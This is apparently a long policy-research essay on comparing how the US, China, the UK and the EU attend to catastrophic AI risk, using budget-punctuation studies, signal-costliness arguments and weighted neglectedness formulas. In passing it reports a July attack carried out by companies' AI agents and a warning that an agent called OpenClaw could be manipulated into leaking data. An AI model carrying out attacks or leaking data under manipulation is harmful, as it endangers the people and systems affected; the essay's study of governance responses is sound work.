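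The researcher compares the signals after the event with those that would have appeared anyway:

response = signals after the event − signals expected without it

Here are the main responses, dated from Hugging Face's disclosure:

| System | Signal | Days after 16 July | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Bill on shutting down dangerous models | 7 | None unless Congress passes it |
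| United States | Letter from 19 House Democrats asking for hearings | 25 | None |
| United States | Senator Hawley's hearing | 76 | None |
| United Kingdom | Letter from the chair of the science committee | 50 | Asks the minister for an answer |
| United Kingdom | Ministerial statement | 53 | £115 million for two programmes |
| European Union | Commission's requests for information | In the following weeks | Puts questions to companies |
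| China | Politburo readout with a clause on AI governance | 14 | General direction to officials |

The American response was the quickest and most varied, but it began with individual members of Congress. The British government responded later, with funding. The European Commission could already use the AI Act, which lets it request information from developers of general-purpose models and provides for fines if they give false or incomplete answers. The EU's response may therefore have had more force than a bill in Congress while giving researchers much less to count. It is also unclear whose attention the requests show. A commissioner may have ordered them, or officials may have sent them as routine enforcement, which would hardly count as political attention.

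China's entry shows why the formula subtracts expected signals. Very little remains after the subtraction, though Xi's two speeches about AI in July could look like a surge. He gave the first, which UDN quotes, on 8 July, before the attack. The second opened a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, a day after the disclosure, and officials had surely prepared it in advance. The Politburo's call on 30 July for a better AI governance system largely repeated its call from April.

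The placement of AI in the July readout, which Xinhua published in full, adds to this evidence. The clause on AI governance is in a paragraph about consumer demand and new industries. A separate paragraph on strengthening "security barriers" covers the property market, local government debt, small banks, unsafe reservoirs and floods, but not AI. Two weeks after the disclosure, the leaders had not publicly listed AI agents among the country's pressing dangers. They may still have discussed the incidents, since this readout, too, ends with a reference to "other matters" studied at the meeting.

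The study session on defence held the same day is no evidence either way, because officials had probably settled its subject before the attack.

Comparing how the four systems responded to an event assumes that it mattered equally to all of them and came at an equally convenient time. Neither was true of the July incidents. The agents belonged to American companies, which Congress can regulate and Beijing cannot. If a Chinese company's agents had carried out an attack, China might have issued a new rule within weeks while Congress passed no law for a long time, or the reverse.

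The July attack also came at an awkward time for this comparison. Parliament in London usually rises in late July and returns in early September, and EU institutions slow down in August. None of the Politburo's published study sessions since 2022 took place in August, although it held an ordinary meeting on 29 August 2025, according to People's Daily Online. A count that ended after six weeks would include the American bill and letter but miss the British letter and statement. An eleven-week count would also include Hawley's hearing and the agreement between Washington and Beijing on a channel for AI incidents. That agreement is perhaps the most relevant Chinese signal of the period, though neither government's account of it mentions the attack.

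Researchers can reduce these problems by studying several events that began in different countries and at different times of year. They should also fix the length of the window before looking at the responses.

### Is a Politburo session worth a hearing?

Whichever method a researcher uses, adding signals from different forums requires a weight for each:

attention = (weight of a session × number of sessions) + (weight of a hearing × number of hearings) + …

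A Politburo study session is similar in format to a hearing, since an expert speaks and politicians listen, but the General Secretary's backing gives it authority closer to that of a British minister's statement. It can be less specific than such a statement, because a minister usually announces a particular decision, while the readout of a session may contain only general directions. Scoring all three on a common scale is therefore a matter of judgement.

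Measuring each signal as a share of its forum's agenda still involves this judgement. The Politburo held 27 study sessions in about 45 months, or roughly seven a year, so one session is about 14% of a year's total. Before the mid-1990s, Congress held about 1,700 hearings a year, so one hearing was about 0.06%. Comparing these shares therefore treats one study session as equal to about 240 hearings of that period. The figure would be lower if Congress held fewer hearings, but it would still depend on how often the two forums meet rather than how much their meetings matter.

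A more honest approach is to report the weight at which the countries' ranking changes. Suppose one year's record contained one Politburo session on AI and 12 comparable hearings in Congress. China would lead only if a session were worth more than 12 hearings. Readers can then decide whether that is plausible. A specialist who thinks a session is worth 5 hearings and one who thinks it is worth 50 would rank the countries differently, but neither would need to redo the count.

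### Choosing a method

The right method depends on the question, and the same data can support a good answer to one question and a poor answer to another:

| Question | Best method | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| How much of a forum's agenda does AI take up? | Share of agenda | Whether the forum hides AI more than other subjects |
| Is a government more concerned than it used to be? | Change against its own past | Whether it has become more or less open |
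| Do several forums in one country point the same way? | Latent-attention model | Whether some forums merely repeat others |
| Which of two governments is more concerned overall? | Latent-attention model with expert ratings and vignettes | Whether the experts know anything beyond the public record |
| Who reacted to a particular danger, and how? | Responses to one event | Whether it concerned all the governments equally |

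For China, change over time is currently the most reliable of these comparisons, because it needs only Chinese documents of the same kind from different years. Neglectedness estimates depend on the question about overall concern, since R is a level, but that question has the weakest evidence. Until somebody runs a suitable expert survey, researchers can answer it only with a range that includes both explanations of the record: less attention, and similar attention with less openness.

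## Whether public attention predicts government action

A Politburo study session and a congressional hearing are hard to compare directly, but researchers can compare what each leads to. Political attention matters for neglectedness mainly because it tends to produce money, staff and rules. Political scientists have studied this process for decades, mostly by analysing budgets, and their results give reason to distrust any single year's record, particularly in a one-party state. There is much less evidence on AI, and a good deal of it shows only that one event followed another.

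### Long stability, sudden change

*Punctuated equilibrium* is the theory that policy stays much the same for long periods and then changes abruptly. Baumgartner, Carammia and colleagues (2017), in *Budgetary change in authoritarian and democratic regimes*, attribute this pattern to scarce attention. Leaders leave most problems alone, and some get worse. When one finally gets attention, leaders have to make a large change because they didn't make smaller ones earlier.

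To test the theory, researchers calculate how much each category of a budget changed each year, pool all the changes and look at the shape of the distribution. *Kurtosis* measures how far the variation comes from a few very large changes:

kurtosis = average of (change − mean)⁴ / [average of (change − mean)²]²

Kurtosis measures how unevenly budget changes are spread over time, regardless of their overall size. Suppose a city's roads budget changes by −2%, −1%, 0%, 1% and 2% equally often, which gives a kurtosis of 1.7. The museums budget stays flat in 18 years out of 20, rises by 10% in one year and falls by 10% in another, which gives a kurtosis of 10. Making every change five times as large would leave both figures the same.

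Most of these studies use *L-kurtosis*, a version of kurtosis that is less sensitive to extreme values. It cannot exceed 1, and it is 0.123 for a normal distribution, the bell curve that many small, independent adjustments would produce.

Government attention usually changes more easily than government action. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found that in the United States, Belgium and Denmark, friction, meaning the rules and bargaining that slow policy change, increases at later stages of the policy process. A committee can call a hearing within weeks, while a law needs many more people to agree. It is therefore normal for a burst of hearings to be followed by no law the next year, and this does not show that the legislators who held them were insincere.

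### Budgets under closed governments

There are good arguments for expecting policy to change either more smoothly or more abruptly in one-party states than in democracies. A leader who doesn't need an independent legislature's consent can adjust policy as soon as advisers notice a problem. But if that leader censors the press and punishes critics, they may not hear about the problem until it is serious.

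Chan and Zhao (2016), in *Punctuated Equilibrium and the Information Disadvantage of Authoritarianism*, tested these ideas on the budgets of China's provinces and autonomous regions from 1995 to 2012. They divided spending into 28 categories, from education to grain reserves, and calculated the yearly change in each category's share of the budget. The average L-kurtosis of these changes was 0.87. Earlier estimates were 0.37 for the United Kingdom's national budget, 0.54 for the US federal budget and 0.40 for the budgets of American states.

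Chan and Zhao attribute the difference to the poorer information that reaches Chinese leaders. Officials have reasons to hide bad news from their superiors, and citizens have few ways to press an issue that leaders have not already chosen to address, so problems go uncorrected until they threaten the regime. Leaders then make drastic changes, with no effective opposition to moderate them.

If this explanation is right, provinces whose officials receive more warnings should adjust their budgets more often and in smaller steps. Chan and Zhao used labour disputes as a measure of warnings, because Chinese officials watch them for signs of wider unrest. Disputes were negatively correlated with L-kurtosis (Kendall's tau = −0.276), which means that in a random pair of provinces, the one with more disputes has the smoother budget about 64% of the time. Guangdong had one of the highest dispute rates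 and the lowest L-kurtosis, 0.66. However, Guangdong is also rich and heavily involved in foreign trade, and a simple correlation can't separate the effects of wealth and trade from the effect of disputes. Tibet ranked high in disputes but had an L-kurtosis of 0.99, which doesn't fit the explanation.

The very high Chinese figures need some caution. Jiangxi and Shaanxi also scored 0.99, which is so close to the maximum that a few enormous changes must dominate their data. Those changes may reflect policy, but a budget category can also jump because it started from almost nothing or because accountants redefined it. When Chan and Zhao checked the effect of small starting amounts, the Chinese average stayed well above the figures for democracies. They describe budget reporting in this period as relatively consistent, but China's finance ministry introduced a new classification of spending in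 2007.

Comparing a place with itself under different governments avoids some of these problems. The table shows the L-kurtosis of budgets in five places. The figures for Hong Kong come from earlier work that Chan and Zhao cite, and the rest come from Baumgartner, Carammia and colleagues. For Russia, Turkey and Brazil, Baumgartner and colleagues used ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights.

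| | Less free period | Freer period |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 0.515 | 0.446 |
| Turkey | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| Brazil | 0.354 | 0.321 |
| Malta | 0.652 under British rule | 0.569 under self-government, 0.483 in 2001–11 |
| Hong Kong | 0.713 before 1985 | 0.49 after 1985 |

L-kurtosis was lower in the freer period in every case, which supports the information argument. But most of these differences are modest, and differences between countries are often larger. Russia's budget in the years Freedom House rated the country "Not Free" was less punctuated than Turkey's in its "Free" years, and slightly less punctuated than the American federal budget. The result also depends on the statistic used, since Brazil's ordinary kurtosis was higher in the freer period (231) than in the less free one (87).

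Hungary provides a longer record that includes communist rule, in which democracy and autocracy differ in degree. Sebők and Berki (2018), in *Punctuated equilibrium in democracy and autocracy*, studied 2,580 observations of Hungarian spending between 1868 and 2013. They found a punctuated pattern overall, with long stability and occasional large changes, and lower kurtosis (fewer extreme changes) under democracy. *Punctuated Equilibrium and Progressive Friction in Socialist Autocracy, Democracy and Hybrid Regimes* compared policy agendas under three Hungarian regimes over 73 years and found a punctuated pattern under autocracy too, much as in developed democracies.

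### National policy in China

Provincial budgets are only indirect evidence of how the Politburo views AI. China lacks a long, reliable series of national budget data, so researchers have turned to documents. In *Policy punctuations and agenda diversity in China*, Qin and Huang (2024) studied the State Council's official gazettes from 1980 to 2019. They found more intense punctuations (abrupt shifts in attention) than in democracies, and more sudden increases than sudden drops. The imbalance may be partly arithmetic, since attention to a subject can grow by 500% but cannot fall by more than 100%.

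In *Punctuated equilibrium in China*, van den Dool compared successive versions of every national law that the National People's Congress amended between 1954 and 2016. Most amendments changed little of the text, but the longer a law had gone without amendment, the more likely its next amendment was to be large.

China's pattern also depends on who is in charge. Chan, Lam and Chen (2021), in *Elite Bargains and Policy Priorities in Authoritarian Regimes*, compared policy agendas under Hu Jintao and Xi Jinping. Agendas have been narrower under Xi, and priorities have changed more often, than under Hu, who shared power more widely among the elite. The contrast was clearest in the forums that the leader controls most directly, so it probably applies to Politburo study sessions. Data from the Hu years are therefore a poor basis for judging how long one of Xi's priorities will last.

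Van den Dool and Jialin Li reviewed 88 Chinese-language articles on punctuated equilibrium. According to Duke Kunshan University's *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory in China* (2022), the articles agreed that Chinese policy is mostly stable with occasional large changes, but offered only limited evidence that these changes are more intense than in democracies. Most of the articles were qualitative and applied the theory loosely. In Duke Kunshan University's *New study sheds light on patterns in government policymaking*, Li said it was still unclear how frequent and how large major policy changes in China are. The review suggests that the conclusion of Chan and Zhao and of Qin and Huang, who measured punctuations directly, rests on a small number of quantitative studies, though it doesn't refute their work.

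### Quiet years and loud years

Suppose a government mentions a risk once a year for nine years and 20 times in the tenth, an average of 2.9 mentions a year. If a researcher studies only one of the first nine years, the 1/R formula will make the risk look 2.9 times as neglected as it would using the ten-year average. If the researcher studies only the tenth year, the risk will look about one-seventh as neglected as it would using that average.

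A quiet year in a one-party state is weak evidence of lasting neglect, because a sudden change may follow a long silence. A burst of attention is also weak evidence of lasting priority, since kurtosis measures how abruptly spending or attention changes, not whether it then stays at the new level, and Xi's priorities seem to change fairly often. Researchers should average over several years where they can. For China, a five-year Politburo term is a natural period because it covers a full cycle of plans and plenums.

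The same caution applies to democracies, though less strongly. The American figure of 0.54 is far above 0.123, and the number of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI jumped in 2023.

Budget studies may also overstate how much a lack of information would hinder Chinese leaders on AI. Chinese leaders need local officials to tell them about unpaid workers in Guizhou, but much of the evidence on dangerous AI is in published papers and foreign news. Leaders may be worse informed about accidents inside Chinese AI companies, whose employees have more to lose by speaking publicly.

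### China from the April 2025 session to the Five-Year Plan

The Chinese chain from attention to action runs through a law and a plan:

- **25 April 2025:** The Politburo held its study session on AI, where Xi asked for better laws, risk monitoring and emergency response.
- **28 October 2025:** The standing committee of the National People's Congress amended the Cybersecurity Law, adding an article on AI. The amendments took effect on 1 January 2026.
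- **March 2026:** The full Congress approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, with provisions on managing AI risks.

The new article in the Cybersecurity Law commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. It doesn't mention catastrophe, and it states policy rather than setting detailed duties for AI companies. Still, it put AI safety into national law six months after the session.

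The timing suggests but does not show that the session led to the article on AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published drafts of the amendments in September 2022 and March 2025. Both dealt mainly with penalties and had no article on AI, so the article was added in the months around or after the session. But DeepSeek was attracting worldwide attention in 2025, and the government was preparing a national programme to spread AI through the economy. Either could also have prompted the article. The law was also due for revision, as it had not been amended since it took effect in 2017.

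The link to the Five-Year Plan is stronger, because the plan's language on emergencies closely matches Xi's. The drafters probably worked from his speech or from a source used for both, such as the national emergency plan of February 2025. The match shows that the policy was consistent, but not that the session caused it.

Neither document shows that China has hired anyone or built anything. AI Safety in China reports that Five-Year Plans shape budgets, regulation and officials' incentives for years, so staff and money may follow. It predicts that lawmakers will keep adding AI provisions to existing laws rather than pass a comprehensive AI law soon. A researcher who records no action until an "AI Law" passes could therefore miss most of it.

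### The United States from hearings to very little federal law

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI models. That September, the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for a licensing system. The link between the hearing and the framework is well documented because the same two senators were responsible for both. But Congress did not enact the framework.

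By the November 2026 elections, Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to guard against catastrophe. The closest it came was a provision in the annual defence act of December 2025 requiring the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. The provision came two and a half years after Altman's testimony, but the timing does not show that the testimony led to it.

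President Biden moved faster, signing Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, so the most direct federal action on dangerous AI lasted less than 15 months. Whether a study found that the government had acted would therefore depend on whether it checked after one year, when the order was in force, or after two, when nothing was.

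Congress failed to pass a law partly by choice and partly because laws are hard to pass. It did act on AI when enough members agreed. On 1 July 2025, six days after the Select Committee's hearing on AI and China, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. This left states free to regulate, and California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September.

The steps from public attention to government action are better documented in California than in Washington. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. The group published its report in June 2025, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the less strict Senate Bill 53, said he had drawn on its recommendations. A researcher who compared only national governments would conclude that American attention to catastrophic risk had produced almost no lasting rules.

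### The United Kingdom from Bletchley to an institute without a bill

Britain acted on AI safety before the Bletchley Park summit made its concern widely known. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. In a speech on 26 October, Rishi Sunak said Britain would establish an AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce, and he launched it at the summit the following week.

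The Prime Minister announced the institute himself, so the link between statement and institution is documented. But the statement did not cause the spending, most of which the government had already promised. Bletchley was partly publicity for action already under way, so a simple count would wrongly include it as a case of attention leading to action within days.

Labour's promised AI law has fared much worse. In the King's Speech of July 2024, in which the monarch read out the new government's programme, the government said it would seek to establish suitable legislation. The speech is among the most authoritative statements a British government makes, but more than two years later the government had not introduced the bill.

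The institute survived the change of government, but the bill never appeared. One explanation is that an institute needs money and willing staff, while a law would impose duties on companies that the government also wanted to attract.

### The European Union from a deal to fines

The EU chain is the easiest to document because the negotiators wrote most of its later steps into the AI Act:

1. **8 December 2023:** Negotiators agreed on the Act in trilogue, including duties for general-purpose models.
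2. **1 August 2024:** The Act entered into force.
3. **2 August 2025:** The duties began to apply to new general-purpose models. Three weeks earlier, the Commission had published a voluntary code of practice that helps developers comply. It asks developers of the most capable models to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
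4. **2 August 2026:** The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Almost 32 months passed between the deal and enforceable duties, so a study with a two-year window would have missed the fines. Lawmakers can commit firmly to rules that take effect years later, although later lawmakers can change the dates, as they did in 2026 for high-risk systems.

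This example makes the EU look too good, however, because the chain starts with an agreement on a law and so was always likely to end in one. The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. If the chain had started with that proposal, the EU would look like Washington.

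The American, British and Chinese examples have a similar problem, since people remember the signals that led to action and those that conspicuously failed to. Four chains of events can illustrate how attention becomes action, but they aren't a basis for estimating how often it does.

### Reasons to speak without acting

A *cheap signal* is a statement that a politician could make about as easily whether or not they mean it. A *costly signal* is one that a politician with no intention of acting would be less willing to send. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways to make a signal costly. A government can sink costs by spending something now, or tie its hands by making it more painful to back down later. Britain's £115 million for AI programmes in September 2026 is an example of sinking costs, at least once ministers spend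 it, and the EU's binding duties are an example of tying hands.

Legislators have particular reasons to make statements that commit them to little. David Mayhew's *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) describes *position-taking*, in which a member of Congress states an opinion that voters or donors may reward even if no policy follows. A member who warns about rogue AI on camera can use the clip in a campaign whether or not a bill passes, and may even benefit if the other party blocks it. British backbenchers have similar incentives, though their party leaders control more of what they can achieve.

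Governments also speak to foreign audiences. On 26 July 2025, China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, three days after the White House published an AI plan centred on American leadership. The Chinese plan has 13 points on subjects including infrastructure, data and help for developing countries. On safety, it calls for risk assessment, shared testing and better emergency response. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation.

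On its own, the Action Plan is a weak predictor of what China will do domestically about catastrophic risk. It mostly sets out what countries should do together, and it contains no budget or deadline for China's own safety work. It also let China present itself as cooperative in a week when the US government was talking about winning.

A statement aimed at a foreign audience can still be true. The call for emergency response matched Xi's domestic instructions from three months earlier, and the Five-Year Plan later included it. Britain also aimed its Bletchley declaration largely at other governments, and the institute it launched there still exists. Researchers should record the audience of each statement and look for a domestic document that assigns the work to somebody.

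A stronger reply in defense of Chinese signals is that the Party's public language binds lower-level officials. According to Chan and Zhao, the Party sets performance targets for administrators, whose careers suffer if they miss them. When the General Secretary asks for a monitoring system, officials have a reason to start building one, and no member of Congress can give an American agency the same reason by asking a question. On this view, one sentence in a readout may predict action better than several hearings.

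This reply is right about the direction of pressure but can easily overstate its strength. Party language binds subordinates, but the General Secretary can still change the party line. Officials also receive far more instructions than they can carry out, so they tend to focus on those backed by targets and inspections. A phrase about emergency response is much more likely to affect their behaviour once it names a responsible body or a date. Chan and Zhao's account of officials who hide bad news suggests that provincial officials could also report having a monitoring system when they have little more than a document describing one.

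Democratic governments also keep more of their promises than cynics assume. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson et al., 2017) examined more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Parties in government generally kept a substantial share of their pledges, and those governing alone kept more than those in coalitions. By that standard, Labour's missing AI bill is a disappointing exception. No comparable study covers pledges on catastrophic AI risk in both democracies and one-party states.

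### A test with signals coded in advance

Researchers could better test whether public attention predicts government action by coding signals before they know what followed, then checking whether the codes predict action equally well in each system. They would apply the claims rule to each passage and record its forum, its audience and what the speaker risked by making it. They would publish the codes so that nobody could revise them after seeing the results. Other coders, who had not seen the signals, would record new budgets, staff and binding rules after one, two and four years.

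A simple version of the analysis, for each system separately, is

action(t + k) = a + b × signals(t) + c × action(t)

Here t is the year of the signals, and k is the number of years between the signals and the check for government action. a is the action expected regardless of the signals, and b is the additional action that follows each extra signal. The last term accounts for action already under way, such as the British taskforce that preceded the Bletchley summit. If b is about the same in China and the United States, the coded signals predict action about equally well in both. If b is three times as large in China, a Chinese signal predicts three times as much additional action as an American one.

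Researchers also need to follow subjects that received no signal. The figures in this example are invented:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Action after a signal | 20 of 40 cases (50%) | 20 of 40 cases (50%) |
| Action without a signal | 5 of 50 cases (10%) | 20 of 50 cases (40%) |
| Difference | 40 points | 10 points |

Country B often acts without any public warning, so its signals add little to a prediction, although they seem as reliable as the other country's if one looks only at the top row. A secretive government could easily look like country B even if its leaders do everything they announce.

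Catastrophic AI risk alone would not provide enough cases for the test. Suppose 50% of signals lead to action in one system and 30% in the other. A researcher would need about 90 signals from each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The Politburo has produced only a handful of signals on AI of any kind, so the test would have to include other severe risks, such as pandemics, nuclear accidents and dangerous chemicals, and assume that governments treat AI in roughly the same way. Researchers could check that assumption as AI cases accumulate.

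The outcomes are also easier to observe in some systems than in others. China publishes the rules that companies must follow, but the budgets and staff numbers of its AI safety bodies are much harder to find. If the government builds a monitoring centre without announcing it, the test will record a signal that led to nothing and underestimate b for China. Binding rules are the fairest outcome to compare, and researchers should report those results separately from results for money and staff.

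Researchers can already code the signals from 2026. By the end of 2028, they could check whether Andy Burnham's Cabinet committee has led to a law or a larger institute, whether Congress has passed anything like the AI Kill Switch Act, and whether the Commission has fined a developer. For China, they could check whether the Five-Year Plan's emergency-response language has led to a rule requiring AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their systems, or to a named body with staff to receive the reports.

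## How the differences bias worldwide neglectedness estimates

A funder choosing between catastrophic AI risk and another problem needs a single worldwide estimate of neglectedness, and may need it before anyone has tested whether Chinese and American signals predict action equally well. The obvious method is to score each country's attention and add up the scores. Any error in a country's score then carries into the total, and countries with more weight distort it more.

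### From country scores to a world total

If a is a country's attention score and w is the weight a researcher gives that country, worldwide attention is

A = Σ w · a

With weights that add up to 1, A is on the same scale as the scores. The weight could stand for several things:

- **Share of frontier development.** Countries whose companies build the most capable systems count most. This suits loss of control, which would most likely begin with such a system.
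- **Power to regulate.** The weight reflects how far a government can change what developers do. The EU gets more weight on this basis, because foreign companies have to follow the AI Act to sell there.
- **Population.** India gets about four times the weight of the United States, although no Indian company is among the leading developers. Population is a poor guide to who could prevent a catastrophe.

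The weights and scores in this example are invented:

| | Weight | Score (0 to 10) | Contribution to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5 | 8 | 4.0 |
| China | 0.3 | Unknown | Unknown |
| European Union | 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 |
| United Kingdom | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 |

The researcher can deal with China's missing score in three ways:

- **Code it as zero.** A = 4.0 + 0 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 5.6.
- **Drop China and rescale the other weights.** A = 5.6 / 0.7 = 8.0.
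- **Let the score run from 0 to 10.** A lies between 5.6 and 8.6.

Scoring a country zero because there is no evidence is the most extreme assumption available. The AI Index comes close to this when it records at most one legislative mention a year for China. Leaving China out gives the same total as scoring it 8, the weighted average of the other three. A researcher who leaves China out because its score is unknown is therefore in effect assuming that its leaders give the risk as much attention as America's do.

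Using A as R in the 1/R formula, an extra unit of effort is worth about 35% less at the top of the range than at the bottom (5.6 / 8.6 = 0.65). If returns instead follow the square-root pattern that Cotton-Barratt mentions for young fields, the difference is about 19%.

The width of the range is China's weight multiplied by the uncertainty in its score, here 0.3 × 10 = 3 points. Weighting the same four by population would give China a weight of about 0.62, and A could be anywhere from 2.7 to 8.9. Added effort would be worth about 70% less at the top of that range than at the bottom. The choice of weights can therefore matter as much as the evidence about China, so researchers should fix the weights before they see the scores.

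Better evidence can also narrow the range. According to 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance*, a 2025 Chinese AI governance framework acknowledges loss of human control and the misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In September 2026, a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks. Documents like these come from below the Politburo and don't show what the top leaders think, but they rule out a score of zero for the Chinese state. If specialists agreed on a score between 3 and 7, A would lie between 6.5 and 7.7, and the gap in the value of extra effort would shrink from 35% to about 16%.

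### Errors in both directions

A missing score is only one of the errors that can enter the total:

| Bias | Scores it distorts most | Estimated attention | Effect on estimated neglectedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a missing record as zero | China | Too low | Too high |
| Overcounting open parliaments | United States, EU, UK | Too high | Too low |
| Counting general AI talk as risk talk | All | Too high | Too low |
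| Overreading the Party's "safety" language | China | Too high | Too low |
| Counting echoes as new signals | All, but especially China | Too high | Too low |
| Relying on English-language sources | China | Usually too low | Usually too high |

Four of the six biases make the risk look less neglected than it is. The net bias could still go the other way, because a single large error can outweigh several small ones. Giving a score of zero to a country with a weight of 0.3 could easily be such an error.

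China's plans for AI emergencies show how easily a researcher could read too much into safety language. Xi called for an AI emergency response system in April 2025, and the Five-Year Plan repeated the idea. A Chinese standards body has since issued guidelines on AI emergency response, but according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, they only briefly mention the risks of the most advanced systems. A researcher who had coded "emergency response" as preparation for a catastrophe would have been mostly wrong about these guidelines.

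The other document is a report by a major state-affiliated think tank. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the report acknowledges loss of control over AGI but ranks it as a medium-to-low governance priority because the think tank considers it unlikely in the near term. A coder who looks only for a clear description of the danger would give this report a high mark, even though it concludes that other problems should come first. So researchers need to record the priority a document gives to a risk as well as how clearly it describes the risk.

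Company promises can mislead in the same way. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed the 2024 Seoul summit's safety commitments had fulfilled them. But the article also called compliance patchy worldwide, so a researcher who discounts Chinese companies' promises for this reason should also discount those of companies elsewhere.

Repeated warnings can be hard to separate from new ones. In mid-March 2026 China's national cybersecurity emergency team warned that attackers could manipulate OpenClaw, an AI agent, into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published its own guidance, and the *People's Daily* reported on the first warning, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The newspaper repeated the earlier warning, while the ministry's guidance was partly new because it warned that people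 could use OpenClaw to spread misinformation. Probably none of these should count as attention to catastrophic risk, though, because the warnings were about ordinary security.

English-language sourcing usually lowers China's score because researchers miss documents that nobody has translated. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that people who don't read Chinese sometimes assume there is no conversation about AI risk in China, and calls this "quite silly". English sources can also raise the score. Newsletters on AI safety in China pick out the passages about safety, so someone who reads only those could conclude that Chinese officials discuss little else. *China x AI Reference List* (2025), a reading list with many English sources, warns against forming very strong views from them.

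### A total that is right by accident

Errors with opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose the researcher in the example codes China as zero and also counts general talk about AI as concern about catastrophe, which adds two points to each of the other scores. The true scores, also invented, are in the right-hand column:

| | Estimated score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 | 6 |
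| China | 0 | 5 |
| European Union | 6 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 8 |
| Weighted total (A) | 5.6 | 5.7 |

The total is almost exactly right, although all four scores are wrong. A funder could still use the total to compare AI with another problem. But a funder who used the same table to choose a country would conclude that China had ignored the risk completely, when its attention was close to America's.

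Fixing only one error can make the total worse. If the researcher learned that China's true score was 5 and changed nothing else, A would rise to 7.1, further from the truth. This is a reason to correct all the scores by the same standard, not to leave China at zero. We don't have real-world values for the right-hand column, so we can't know that the errors cancel.

### When the lower score matters more

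The weighted sum assumes that attention in one country can make up for a lack of it elsewhere. With the weights above, a three-point rise in the United States cancels out a five-point fall in China. The assumption is plausible for some kinds of work. If American officials fund work on a safety technique and the researchers publish it, Chinese developers can use it too.

It is much less plausible if the risk needs both Washington and Beijing to act. Suppose companies in both countries could build a system that escapes human control, with consequences everywhere. Strict American rules would do nothing to prevent the accident in China. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this a *weakest-link* problem in a 1983 article. He imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds the stretch of dyke along his own land, so the height of the lowest stretch decides whether everyone gets flooded. For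 the two countries, the formula becomes

A = the lower of a(United States) and a(China)

Here are both measures for different Chinese scores, with the American score still at 8:

| China's score | Weighted sum | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 2 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 5 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 10 | 8.6 | 8 |

Uncertainty about China dominates the weakest-link estimate, which ranges from 0 to 8, while the sum varies by a factor of about 1.5. Coding a missing record as zero also distorts the weakest-link estimate far more than the sum, because the risk looks infinitely neglected however much the other governments do.

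The two measures can favor work in different countries. Under the weighted sum, an extra point of attention adds 0.5 to A in the United States and 0.3 in China. Under the weakest link, if China's true score is below 8, the Chinese point adds 1 and the American point adds nothing, but if it is above 8, only the American point matters. A funder therefore needs to know which country is behind, and the public record is least informative on that question.

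Neither measure fits the whole problem. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) compiled public statements by technical and policy leaders in the US and China, and they expect both countries to play an important role in managing the dangers of advanced AI. That supports giving China a large weight, but a weighted sum could do that. 80,000 Hours describes reducing existential risk from AI as a global public good. Each country bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so all of them tend to do too little. This explains why attention might be low everywhere, but it doesn't show whether one country's effort can replace another's.

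The best argument for giving the sum some weight is that countries are not equally close to building dangerous systems. As long as American companies are ahead, American rules would remove a good part of the risk even if China did nothing. The weakest-link approach becomes more accurate as Chinese developers catch up, or if a dangerous model's weights are free to download, since people can then run it in whichever country has the loosest rules.

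The weakest-link formula should also include only countries where a failure could by itself cause a catastrophe. Some small state has surely never discussed catastrophic AI risk, so if every government were included, the lowest score would be zero whatever the major powers did. A lower attention score also doesn't necessarily mean that a government does less to prevent a catastrophe. If one sentence from the General Secretary prompts more officials to act than ten congressional hearings do, China could have the lower score without being the weaker link.

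### The field census of 2025

Many neglectedness estimates count the people working on a problem instead of political signals. That avoids comparing a hearing with a Politburo session, but a list of workers can have gaps for the same countries as a list of hearings.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed recent count of people working on AI safety. McAleese listed organisations in the field and estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each, so that two half-time researchers count as one. For each organisation, he looked at its team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. His estimates add up to about 600 FTEs in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, compared with 300 and 100 in his count for 2022.

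This method works best for organisations with an English website and staff who use LinkedIn. Only one entry on the technical list is plainly Chinese, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs out of 604. The non-technical list has four:

- Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence: 12
- China AI Safety and Development Association: 10
- Concordia AI: 8
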